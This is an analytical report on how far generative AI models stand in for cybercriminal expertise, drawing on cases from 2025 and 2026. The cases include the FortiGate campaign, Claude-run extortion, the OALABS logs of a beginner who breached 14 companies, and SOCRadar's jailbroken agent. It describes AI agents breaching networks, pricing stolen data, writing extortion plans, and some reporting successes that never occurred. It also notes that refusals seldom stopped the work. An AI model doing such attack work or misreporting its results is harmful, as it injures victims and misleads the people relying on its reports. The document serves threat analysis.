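# Generative AI as a substitute for a hacking group's own expertise in judging and improving its attack capabilities

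## What a hacking group has to know, and how a model's help is measured

A threat group is a set of people, criminal or state-backed, who carry out cyberattacks together over time. Some do it for money, often by locking a victim's files and demanding a ransom. Others steal secrets or do damage for a government. A group needs people who know which targets are worth attacking, whether its tools will work on them, how to build better tools, how to run the operation, and what to do when the plan fails. Until recently, groups hired those people, trained them, or bought their services from other criminals. Generative AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are another source of this knowledge because they can write code, explain software and answer technical questions. It is hard to judge how far they replace people without first specifying which people, which work, and what the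 model's help is being compared with.

### Who does the work

Much of what outsiders know about the inner workings of criminal hacking groups comes from the leaked chats of Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups from 2020 to 2022. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attackers charge for the key.) A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the chats in February 2022 in response to the Russian invasion. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) examined more than 168,000 messages and found teams for management, development and infrastructure, access operations (getting into victims' networks) and negotiations. In one message, a manager with the alias "mango" lists the payroll for one part of the operation, which included a main team of 52, 16 reverse engineers (who take finished software apart to see how it works), six researchers, four people gathering intelligence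 from open sources, and a new team of three. The payroll for these 81 people was $146,294 a month.

Most of this work was dull. Gray and colleagues conclude that Conti's most important members were probably the managers who oversaw the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. The group also recruited through ordinary Russian job sites, and some workers asked in the chats why they were paid in cryptocurrency and what their employer did. So some of the group's technical workers could not have judged an attack, because they did not know they were contributing to one.

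A small core of Conti's members seems to have made these judgements. Cornell, Roughan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network*, followed 450 user IDs over twenty months and found that at least half wrote to no more than two others. The most active accounts stayed visible throughout, while those at the edge of the network came and went. One person may have used several IDs, so the core could be even smaller than it appears.

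Other groups split the work between separate businesses. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) describes an arrangement in which an operator develops ransomware and leases it to affiliates, who earn a commission for getting into networks, deploying the ransomware and negotiating. *Inside LockBit* (2025) traced the ransoms of one such operator, LockBit, and found that they were split almost immediately in a near-constant ratio of 20 to 80, with the smaller share probably going to LockBit and the larger to the affiliate who picked the victim and ran the attack. The larger share may be pay for risk as much as for skill, but it suggests that the software was worth less than the affiliate's work.

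States face a longer list of requirements. More than 40 had publicly set up a military cyber command by 2022, but few seemed able to do much with it. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, explains this with five requirements, abbreviated PETIO: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure. He considers people the most important. Besides hackers, a cyber command needs linguists, analysts who know the target country, lawyers, strategists, and "targeteers", who nominate targets and help plan operations. He thinks exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, get too much attention. Attackers can do well enough with flaws the software's maker already knows about, provided they understand the target better than the defender does.

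Infrastructure includes the servers and internet addresses that an operation runs on, databases of possible targets, and "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for training and testing. Testing is among the hardest parts. Smeets describes an extreme case in Hear This Idea's interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. Before the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, the United States and Israel, the alleged attackers, rebuilt the Iranian installation with real centrifuges and repeatedly tested their code on it, which took nuclear scientists as well as programmers. Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence unit, improved its attacks on Ukraine's power grid as it came to understand that grid. This kind of expertise is mostly specific to one system, and probably little of it is in public text that a model could learn from. Most criminal gangs do without lawyers and test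 centrifuges.

### Judging what is within reach, and extending the reach

Capability assessment and capability improvement are the two functions that matter most to whether a model can replace a group's own expertise. Assessment means judging whether the group can reach a goal with its current people, tools and access, as a targeteer does when turning down a target. Improvement means changing tools, skills or organisation to bring a goal within reach, as a programmer does by writing a new tool. Recovering from a failed plan takes both, because the group has to work out whether the goal was out of reach or the method was wrong before it can decide what to fix.

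A hacking group that underestimates its abilities passes up targets it could reach, and outsiders don't hear about it. If a group overestimates its abilities, it wastes time and exposes itself. According to Smeets, attackers generally abandon the infrastructure that directly ran an operation once the operation fails. That infrastructure can be expensive; Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on what it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. Discovery also makes later attempts less likely to succeed. Iranian engineers at first mistook Stuxnet's damage for ordinary malfunction, but they would be unlikely to make that mistake again.

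When police broke into LockBit's systems, they found that 194 affiliates had used its services up to February 2024. Up to 114 of them had paid thousands to join and never made any money, yet still became police targets, according to the UK National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Assuming that everyone who negotiated with a victim had also built an attack, 46 of the 114 never built one, 29 built one but never reached a negotiation, and 39 negotiated but apparently got nothing. Poor assessment does not explain all of these failures, since some of the 46 may have lost interest, and the 39 did get into a network but met a victim who would not pay. But the fact that up to 59% of affiliates earned nothing with a professional tool is consistent with the idea that they lacked something other than the tool.

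### Substitution, amplification and agents

A model can help with either function through substitution, which supplies expertise the user lacks, or amplification, which makes the user's existing expertise go further or faster. Writing a working script for someone who cannot program is substitution, while writing the same script in a minute for a programmer who would have needed an afternoon is amplification. Because the output can be identical, distinguishing the two requires knowing what the user could do before getting the model's help.

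The distinction matters because substitution changes who can attack, while amplification mostly changes how much existing attackers get done. Substitution is also harder to rely on, because users who lack the expertise can't check the model's answers. This is often tolerable for code, since a broken script usually fails as soon as the user runs it. A wrong judgement about whether a target is within reach doesn't show until the group has spent weeks on it. Models will therefore probably replace the people who improve tools sooner than the people who judge feasibility, though this becomes less certain as the models' own judgement improves.

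How much skill the user needs also depends on whether the model carries out the steps itself. A chatbot gives advice, and the user needs some skill to apply it, read the result and ask the next question. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can carry out steps, detect its own errors and try again, and the user needs less of that skill.

In February 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*. The report is a fair record of what informed people expected then. It predicted that generative AI would help attackers mainly with deceptive messages and with gathering public information faster, and that it would help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. It found little sign that models were better than existing tools at finding software flaws, and no evidence that models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation could complete several stages of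 an attack without a human.

### Stages of an attack and levels of attacker

An attack is a sequence of steps, and help with one may be worth little if the group gets stuck at another. The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue, ATT&CK, of tactics and techniques used in real cyberattacks. In early 2024 it divided attacks into 14 steps, which DFRLab condensed into five. Attackers collect information about the target (reconnaissance), get into its systems (gaining access), acquire more rights and move to other machines (privilege escalation and lateral movement), and then carry out their aim, such as stealing or encrypting files (impact). Throughout, they try to avoid detection (evasion of defences). Researchers use the catalogue to specify where in an attack a model helped.

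Attackers differ as much as stages do. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts them into states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders, but he adds that the categories overlap, and that criminal organisations sometimes consist of state hackers working on the side. Such labels describe motive better than ability. For ability, the usual yardstick is a scale of five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, from the research organisation RAND (2024). Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, which are upper bounds for a single operation:

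| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Many world-renowned criminal groups; industrial spies; insiders |
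| OC4 | 100, from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The scale rates operations, so one group can appear at several levels, depending on how much effort it puts into a given attack. Conti's 81 people under one manager were the standing staff of a business and did not all work on one victim, so their number alone does not put a Conti operation above OC3. RAND also describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum, with no sharp steps between them.

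The OC levels also complicate measuring a model's help, because each one bundles expertise with money, staff, infrastructure and, from OC4 upwards, state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. A model can supply some of the expertise and part of the labour, but not legal cover. A claim that a model "turns an OC2 attacker into an OC3 attacker" therefore needs a list of which of these resources changed.

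### Uplift and its arithmetic

Uplift is the difference between what someone achieves with a model and what they would achieve without it. The same result can be expressed as several different numbers. Suppose 100 beginners try a practice task with a web browser and the usual free tools, and 20 succeed. Another 100 beginners also get a model, and 30 succeed. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5, which is 50 percent more successes. If the successful people needed an average of ten hours without the model and six with it, the uplift is also four hours saved, or 40 percent less time.

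These measures are all valid, but they behave differently when success rates are very low or very high. If successes rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the ratio is 2 but the gain is only one percentage point. If they rise from 80 in 100 to 90 in 100, the gain is 10 points but the ratio is only 1.125, even though the number of failures has halved. Average finishing times can also mislead, because usually only the people who finish are counted. If a model helps slow beginners finish when they otherwise wouldn't have, the average can rise even though everyone has become faster.

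The measured benefit of a model also depends on what people have when they work without it. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that only 5 of 100 beginners would succeed with no internet and no tools at all. Compared with them, the 30 successes with the model are a sixfold increase, but most of that increase comes from internet access and existing tools. Real attackers have the internet and many free hacking tools, so the baseline should include both. DFRLab notes that network scanners are widely available, and that an experienced hacker will probably find it easier to use one than to have a model write another. If a group already runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, a fair baseline for a newer model includes the old one.

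DFRLab ran its own experiment in June 2023. Four participants, three of them with no coding experience, worked through online hacking games, using ChatGPT for some levels and Google Search and other web resources for the rest. The results suggested that ChatGPT helped novices reach working code and commands faster, but that novices were poorly equipped to notice its mistakes. This was the right comparison for measuring the model's help, but four participants were far too few for any percentage to be meaningful.

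Uplift on one stage is also weak evidence of uplift on a whole attack. In another invented example, an attack has five stages, and a group has a 50 percent chance of getting through each stage it reaches. It completes about 3 percent of its attacks. If a model makes success at one stage certain, the figure doubles to about 6 percent, which is still low. If the group has no chance of getting through one of the other stages, it completes no attacks, however good the model's help is.

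### Where the evidence comes from

Incident reports, such as Amazon's account of a small criminal group that used commercial models for planning in 2026, describe real attacks on real victims, but they cover only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to publish. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Careless attackers are more likely to be caught, so published cases overrepresent them, which partly explains any clumsiness seen in attackers caught using models.

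Recovered chat logs give the most direct view of a group's reasoning, because they preserve what people asked and in what order. They are available only when someone leaked them or left them exposed, and they are rarely complete. Conti's records have a gap of about ten weeks, and one of its managers kept asking colleagues for other ways to communicate. Studies of accounts banned by an AI company cover many more people, but only those the company caught on its own service. They miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Posts on criminal forums cover people whom no AI company can observe, but forum users boast, advertise and complain, and a skilled group has good reason to say nothing there.

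Of these sources, only controlled trials, such as a randomised RAND trial with 157 people, measure uplift directly, because they compare people who have a model with similar people who do not. Their weakness is a lack of realism. Many use capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice tasks on purpose-built systems where finding a hidden text string proves success. Participants already have a goal and know that a solution exists, so the exercise leaves out most of the capability assessment. Studies of penetration testers, professionals who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, get closer to real networks, but testers do not risk losing a server or being arrested if they set off an alarm. Risk estimates can cover attacks that have not happened yet by combining experts' guesses about the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage, but there is seldom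 an outcome to check these guesses against.

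## A small criminal group that planned with commercial models, 2026

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, using at least two commercial AI models to plan the work and write much of the code. The attacker was one person or a small group, probably motivated by money, with no known link to a government. The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS. It is useful here because the attacker left the plans, and notes on how the plans turned out, where the researchers could read them.

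The firewalls were Fortinet FortiGate devices. A firewall sits between an organisation's network and the internet, and staff often connect through it from outside. It also stores passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker searched for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on accounts that required nothing else to log in. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaws in the firewalls' software.

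The attacker used the stolen passwords to enter the networks behind some of the firewalls. In several organisations, the attacker took over the central directory, which controls everyone's accounts and permissions, and copied the complete password database. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which ransomware gangs often disable before encrypting files. AWS considers this possible preparation for ransomware, but reports no encrypted files and no ransom.

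The evidence comes from a server that the attacker used to host tools and left open to the public. It held unencrypted attack plans, victims' settings, source code and working notes. AWS did not name the AI models the attacker used. An independent researcher analysed more than 1,400 files from what appears to be the same server and identified DeepSeek and Claude as two of the models, according to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* (2026).

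### Plans with odds attached

The attacker used models to both assess and improve attack capabilities. For assessment, the models wrote plans that broke an attack into steps, gave expected success rates and time estimates, and ranked the tasks by priority. In a larger group, an experienced manager or targeteer would do this work. The plans also cited academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks. AWS takes this as a sign that the attacker follows that research, though a model could have added the citations without being asked.

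To improve its capabilities, the attacker had the models write scripts in several programming languages to sort stolen files, manage scans and collect the results. AWS says this much custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team. The attacker used one model as the main tool for programming, planning and general assistance, and another for extra planning help when stuck inside a particular network. In one case the attacker gave a model a full description of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach further systems that the existing tools could not open.

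That request needed both functions, but the attacker asked only for a plan, without asking whether a workable one existed. A human specialist might have said that none did. AWS does not report how the model responded or whether the plan worked.

Some of the models' work went beyond advice. CyberInsider reports that the attacker had allowed Claude to run several attack tools without asking for approval each time, which makes it an agent for that part of the operation. In one deployment, the attacker's software worked through 2,516 targets in 106 countries and passed what it found to models, which ranked targets and wrote plans. Many of those targets may have yielded nothing.

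### Where the plans stopped working

The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. According to the notes on the server, victims had already fixed the flaw, had closed the necessary connection, or ran an operating system that the flaw did not affect. AWS found the commands in the plans technically accurate, but when a target differed from the plan, the attacker could not adapt, work out why an attempt had failed, or find another way in. The attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

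The attacker had access to models throughout, so either the models could not supply the missing skill or the attacker did not know how to prompt them for it. AWS does not say which. Either way, the models only partly substituted for expertise. They supplied a plan and the code to carry it out, but the operation still lacked someone who could interpret an unexpected result.

For one victim, the final assessment on the server described key systems as "well-protected", with no usable way in. This may well have been an accurate judgment of the attacker's capabilities, but it was written after the attempts. AWS does not say who wrote it. A model may have written it, since the attacker also used models for reports.

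This attacker could find out whether an attack would work by trying it, and lost little when it failed, because there were always other networks to try. Failure does more harm to a group with one chosen target. The campaign is therefore a weak test of whether a model can replace a targeteer, since an attacker who will take any victim hardly needs one.

### How far to trust the success rates

AWS did not publish a check of the plans' accuracy, which would require knowing the success rate the model gave for each step, whether the attacker tried it, and what happened. The failures alone do not show that the estimates were wrong, since a step with a 30 percent chance of success should fail seven times in ten. The reasons for failure are more informative. A success rate that doesn't account for whether the particular target has been patched, or which operating system it runs, is a guess about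 a typical target.

Research on other tasks suggests that the rates were probably too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave agents 100 difficult software tasks and had the same models estimate the chance of success. They used models that were current at the time of the campaign, and every one was overconfident:

| Model | Average estimate after reviewing the finished work | Actual success |
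|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An attack plan needs its estimates before the work starts, and at that stage Gemini's average was 99 percent.

A model that overstates every task's probability of success by the same 15 points still ranks the tasks correctly, and an attacker needs only the ranking to choose what to try first. The overstatement matters more for deciding whether to try at all. Kaddour and colleagues tested how well models rank tasks by measuring the probability that a model gives a higher estimate to a task it will complete than to one it will fail, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For estimates made before starting the tasks, the three models scored between 0.53 and 0.64, with wide margins of error, so their rankings were only a little better than a random order.

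Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a similar result on programming tasks. Every model overestimated its chances of success before trying a task, though most could tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. In one experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row, about half of them within its ability, and gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50 percent, even though it could see its earlier failures. Some models still learned to turn down more contracts and made a profit, while others hardly changed. The models' decisions made sense given their estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, which would make a model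 that foresees its failures more useful to an attacker.

These experiments used programming tasks, and the models in the firewall campaign sometimes had detailed information about the target, which may have helped. *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer match, a test of three AI penetration-testing systems on practice targets with publicly known flaws. In 360 runs the systems reported 132 successes, but the researchers confirmed only 69 when they checked the records. The systems used older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, and their errors were about finished attempts, not forecasts. Such errors are still relevant to the attacker's notes, because a model that writes the reports may record successes that never happened.

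Models have remained overconfident since the campaign, though the problem may be shrinking. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, while two small models were off by 22 to 41 points. The tasks differ from those of Kaddour and colleagues, so comparing the two sets of results does not establish a trend. The strongest closed models might do better. A group choosing among many targets could probably tolerate an error of 15 points.

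### Scale without depth

AWS concludes that the attacker's advantage came from efficiency and scale, not deeper technical skill. It rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium, enough to run standard attack tools and automate routine work but weak in custom development and in solving problems during an attack. A model that helps such a person run those tools against hundreds of networks mostly amplifies existing ability. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* (2026), Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, puts more emphasis on AI lowering the barrier to entry, which is a claim about substitution. The custom software is the best evidence for his view, since the attacker probably could not have written much of it alone.

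Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that a server whose address Amazon had published was running a ready-made, open-source platform that connects AI models to more than 100 security tools. The platform's developer had put it online in November 2025. The attacker therefore used some existing software rather than building the whole operation from scratch with a chatbot, and part of what looks like a model's help in developing tools may have come from this free platform.

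AWS called the attacker's progress inside networks "shallow", which describes the difficulty of the work better than the damage. An organisation that loses its complete password database has suffered a serious breach, even if the attack was easy. In at least one case, though, the most powerful administrator account had a weak or reused password, and breaking into 600 firewalls with poor passwords does not by itself put the attacker above OC1 on RAND's scale.

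The scale is also less remarkable beside a later campaign against the same make of firewall. Greig (2026), in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*, reports that attackers using reused or leaked credentials had compromised more than 86,000 devices in 194 countries, over 140 times as many as in the Amazon case. That campaign ran for months, and an internal file listed more than 20 affiliates with defined roles. The attackers encrypted systems belonging to at least 12 organisations. They also spent heavily on AI tools, so the campaign is not evidence of what people achieve without models, but it shows that many of these firewalls had weak or stolen passwords. The number of devices a campaign reaches probably depends more on how many have such passwords than on the skill of the attacker or the model.

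AWS claims that such an operation would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. This is plausible, but it is an expert judgement that isn't based on a comparison. The results are well documented, but nobody knows how many firewalls this attacker would have reached with ordinary scanning tools and no model, so the uplift is unknown.

The case for AI use is strong, although some of the clues are weak. AWS points to code comments that only repeat the name of a function, more effort spent on formatting than on functionality, and programs that break on unusual input. Human beginners write code like that too, and AI-written code would not show these signs if a skilled person had tidied it up. The attack plans are better evidence, as are the folders CyberInsider describes, which had Claude's name on them and contained stored prompts.

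Skill is harder to infer from files. An attacker who moves on from a defended target may be out of ideas, or may be competent and have hundreds of easier targets waiting. Repeated failures to adapt or to repair a broken attack are better evidence of limited skill. Finished scripts and plans still do not show what the attacker could have done without AI. AWS published none of the conversations behind them, whereas in another case, the chat logs of a beginner who breached 14 companies preserve the user's own questions.

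### Two precedents from 2025

Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) had described one criminal who used Claude to run attacks and another who used it to build a product. The first, an extortionist, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and emergency services. The extortionist threatened to publish stolen data rather than encrypting the victims' files, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, occasionally more.

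The agent helped to plan the attacks as well as carry them out. It worked out how to enter networks and which data to take, and analysed victims' finances to set the ransom. Conti had separate staff for intrusions and negotiations. Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from each victim, such as blackmailing the organisation or selling its data. A simulated example in Anthropic's report includes an estimated probability of success. This extends capability assessment from whether an attacker can get in to whether the victim will pay, which is where some of LockBit's affiliates had failed. Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, so these estimates are as untested as those in the firewall plans. The extortionist had given the agent a written guide to preferred methods, which suggests that the extortionist had some expertise and that the agent was at least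 partly amplifying it rather than replacing it.

The other case looks more like substitution. A seller based in the United Kingdom had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025, in packages priced from $400 to $1,200. According to Anthropic, this person seemed unable to build the complicated parts or fix problems without Claude, yet the ransomware had working encryption and ways of avoiding detection. The report gives no number of buyers or victims. If Anthropic is right about the seller, a model had by then replaced much of the expertise needed to make a saleable tool, though customers still had to get into a network and deploy it themselves.

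However, heavy use of a model does not show that the user lacks skill. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied on Claude for most of the programming. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Claude probably amplified this developer's existing skill.

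## Chat logs recovered from attackers, from beginners to experts

For several other attacks, researchers have recovered the attackers' conversations with the models. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save each session's history on the machine where they run, and attackers sometimes leave that machine open to the internet or run the agent on someone else's server.

These histories are unusually direct evidence because they contain the user's requests, the agent's steps, the model's written reasoning and the results of those steps. They show whether the user specified every detail or asked only for a result, which helps to separate amplification from substitution. They also preserve failed attempts, which criminals have little reason to advertise. They don't show what the attacker did away from the agent, such as selling stolen data, or what the attacker could have done without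 it.

### One beginner, 14 companies

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, released by the security research group OALABS in June 2026, contains the largest published set of logs from a single attacker. The attacker had broken into a server and was using it as a base for further attacks. The server's owner noticed, copied the attacker's working files and passed them on. The files included more than 1,000 agent sessions, so many that OALABS had Claude write a program to help sort them. The attacker had copied Claude Code from a software developer's server, along with the history of the developer's ordinary work on websites.

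The files document breaches of at least 14 companies. Claude did almost all of the hacking, and Codex did a small part. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's instructions were often only a few words long and named no method. Claude found out which services a target exposed to the internet, looked for known flaws in them, wrote code to exploit the flaws, checked that it had got in, and collected data and passwords. OALABS concludes that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical work that the attacker seemed to lack. Claude substituted for the attacker's expertise more than AI did in the firewall campaign, where the attacker could at least run standard tools.

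The attacker also left some of the judging to the agent. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentary on the case, quotes a message in which he asks the agent whether an attacker has any chance of taking control of a system, which is a basic capability assessment. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the overconfident models in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, so its answers may have been too optimistic, though this attacker too could check them by trying the attack.

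After each successful breach, Claude wrote a report on how it had got in and estimated the dollar value of the stolen data. In one session it ranked several victims by value in a report titled "Goldmine". The attacker eventually obtained a list of ways to profit, including extortion, selling data or access, email fraud and direct theft. He still needed a buyer or a victim willing to pay, and nothing in the logs shows that he made any money. He may have made a sale that the agent couldn't record, but on the available evidence he resembles the LockBit affiliates who got into networks and were never paid.

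These logs contain only ten refusals in more than 1,000 sessions. Refusals seldom stopped the work, either in these logs or in the others that researchers have studied, and attackers can fall back on open-weight models.

The attacker's own carelessness gave him away. He ran the agents on a server he did not control, left the full session histories there, and used the same agent for personal matters, which led OALABS to a probable identity. An agent can do what a beginner asks and still leave gaps like these, because the beginner doesn't know which questions to ask.

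### What prior skill changes

*Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) draws on a wider collection of logs and related files, which Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, gathered from many actors. It sorts their use of models into three categories. Some actors used a model to write malicious tools. Others used one to scale up criminal operations, including an actor who built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. The rest used one to find software flaws that they could report for a reward, sell or exploit.

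Skill varied widely within each category, and Talos found that it largely determined the results. Beginners got tools that technically worked but did little, and they could not improve them. Experts built effective platforms for breaking into networks, or steadily found software flaws that the makers did not know about.

One of the beginners wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic, usually from many hijacked devices at once. This person knew what the tool should do but little about programming, so they had a model write all of it. The operator soon seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Then devices failed to connect properly, the program turned out to be too large, and the operator had to go back to the model with another basic request for every repair. By this time the model's replies had begun to include objections to the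 project, so the operator's lack of skill may not have been the only cause of the difficulty. Still, the operator depended on the model for repairs that a programmer could have made alone.

The operators of Hephaestus, a system of AI agents, were far more advanced. The system can carry out an attack with no human involved, from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold in the victim's network. It has more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures for the stages of an attack, and it uses paid services that collect leaked passwords and scan the internet. Its operators ran several campaigns over months and broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia. Models may well have written many of the procedures, but somebody still had to know what stages an attack has, what each one needs and which outside data is worth buying. Smeets would call this organisational structure,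 and here people seem to have designed it while the agents did the work.

Most of Talos's cases fall between these two:

| Actor | Prior skill, as Talos judged it | What the model did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk-mail operator | Strong in email, weaker in programming | Built and ran the mailing platform | A working platform with persistent faults |
| Credential thief | Moderate at running attacks, weaker in programming | Helped turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system | Data from 54 targets, out of a list of 9,180 |
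| Security tester, possibly working with permission | Junior to intermediate | Carried out more than 500 actions and drafted a report | Mixed; one attack made about 1.9 million password guesses without a login |
| Cryptocurrency miner | Moderate at running servers, weaker in programming | Administered servers; no proven link to the mining tools | Up to 582 hijacked machines mining, and some income |

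The mail operator's skills were the most uneven. This person understood how email providers judge senders and limit their traffic, but left the programming to the model and often told it only what result they wanted. Throughout the recorded period, the platform's messages failed a check that providers use to confirm who sent them, and Gmail eventually slowed the mail down. The operator noticed when a report looked implausible, such as one that listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered, and told the model to find the fault. Someone who knew less about email might have accepted that report. Even so, the model spent a substantial part of the sessions fixing problems that its own earlier changes had caused.

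The OALABS attacker's very short instructions are weak evidence of low skill, since the experienced mail operator in this case gave them too. A user's questions are better evidence. The security tester in the table, for example, repeatedly asked how to run code that the model had written, which a competent programmer would not need to ask. OALABS is probably still right that its attacker had little skill, since it had more than 1,000 sessions to go on.

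It is unclear how much AI contributed to the cryptocurrency miner's operation. The operation made money, and the attacker used AI throughout the server environment, but Talos found no conversation linking a model to the creation of the mining tools. The attacker also discussed having four AI workers divide up the work and take orders by phone message, but Talos found no sign that this system ever ran. Someone who saw only the server and the income could easily have credited AI with the whole operation.

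Perhaps the fairest comparison in the collection is between two people hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of flaws in their products. One, apparently a legitimate researcher, gave the model a written brief listing which systems it could test, which kinds of flaw the company would pay for, how much each was worth and what proof to keep. This produced more than 40 catalogued findings, each with its own evidence and a draft report, though the company still had to accept them. The other, a novice, asked for critical flaws of every kind at once, gave no direction and grew frustrated with the results. Talos thinks reports produced this way are likely to have little value, and that the people who send them won't be able to answer questions about them. Both hunters had a capable model and much the same task, but the novice lacked a sense of where to look and what would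 count as proof, which is close to capability assessment.

The logs also show how less skilled users respond to failure. When the security tester's password guessing produced nothing, the tester asked the model to guess in larger batches and try another username. Another operator mostly urged the agent on while it took more than 4,200 actions, many of them against websites that stream from surveillance cameras. The agent found recordings it could open without an account. It then tried to take over a server, failed repeatedly, and eventually recorded the failure itself. A specialist might have stopped sooner or changed the approach, but a few hundred more attempts take the user very little effort when an agent makes them.

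Talos based its conclusion about skill on case studies rather than a count. It also judged skill partly from the files that contain the results, so an actor whose tool kept failing was more likely to look unskilled. This is less of a problem for the bug bounty comparison, because the two hunters' instructions differed before any results came in. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts is better suited to testing whether skill correlates with risk.

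### Breaching a system and building something that lasts

The OALABS and Talos accounts seem to disagree. In one, an agent makes up for missing expertise well enough to breach 14 companies, while in the other, beginners are stuck with poor tools. Part of the explanation is that a breach has to work only once, against any one of many targets, while a lasting capability, such as a network of hijacked televisions, has to keep working as devices drop out and the software accumulates faults. The cryptocurrency miner ended up concentrating on reconnecting lost machines instead of improving the method of breaking in, and an attempt to make the mining software restart itself worked on relatively few of them.

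The number of breaches is also weak evidence of skill unless the number of attempts is known. The credential thief got data from about 0.6 percent of the systems on the target list. At that rate, 14 breaches would take about 2,400 targets, which is not many for automated tools. OALABS's attacker may have done much better than that, but cheap attempts can produce large totals. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a researcher watching one person break into the websites of more than 100 companies in a couple of weeks. A few thousand dollars is within the budget of a single OC2 operation on RAND's scale.

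A case from November 2026 gives a better idea of how often an unskilled person's agent fails. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* summarises research by the security company SOCRadar on an operator who typed 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent in nine days, and who had trouble finding the files it produced. The agent went after more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of them in depth:

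| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Breached | 2 |
| Partly breached | 3 |
| Resisted the attack | 4 |
| Reconnaissance only | 5 |

The operator stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The agent got in through a weak administrator password on a storage system and an old flaw the insurer had never fixed, for which attack code was already public. It found 49 bank addresses but could reach none of them, and 11 scripts it wrote to get past one-time login codes all failed. As in the firewall campaign, ordinary defences were enough to stop these attempts. The success rate across all 50 or so targets was probably lower than among the 14, if SOCRadar chose those 14 for the amount of activity against them.

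This operator relied largely on other people's tools and on the model. The agent came from a toolchain that SOCRadar had already linked to a more skilled group, and the activity stopped on 14 November, when the operator lost access to the model. Someone with the expertise could have continued by hand. Malicious programs on victims' machines kept reporting back until the next day, so the harm did not end immediately.

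The borrowed capability was effective while it lasted. A follow-up, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), reports that the same operator's agent took over 1,093 servers in four weeks. All of them ran Metabase, a program for displaying data, which suggests that the agent was repeating one successful kind of attack rather than learning to break into many kinds of system.

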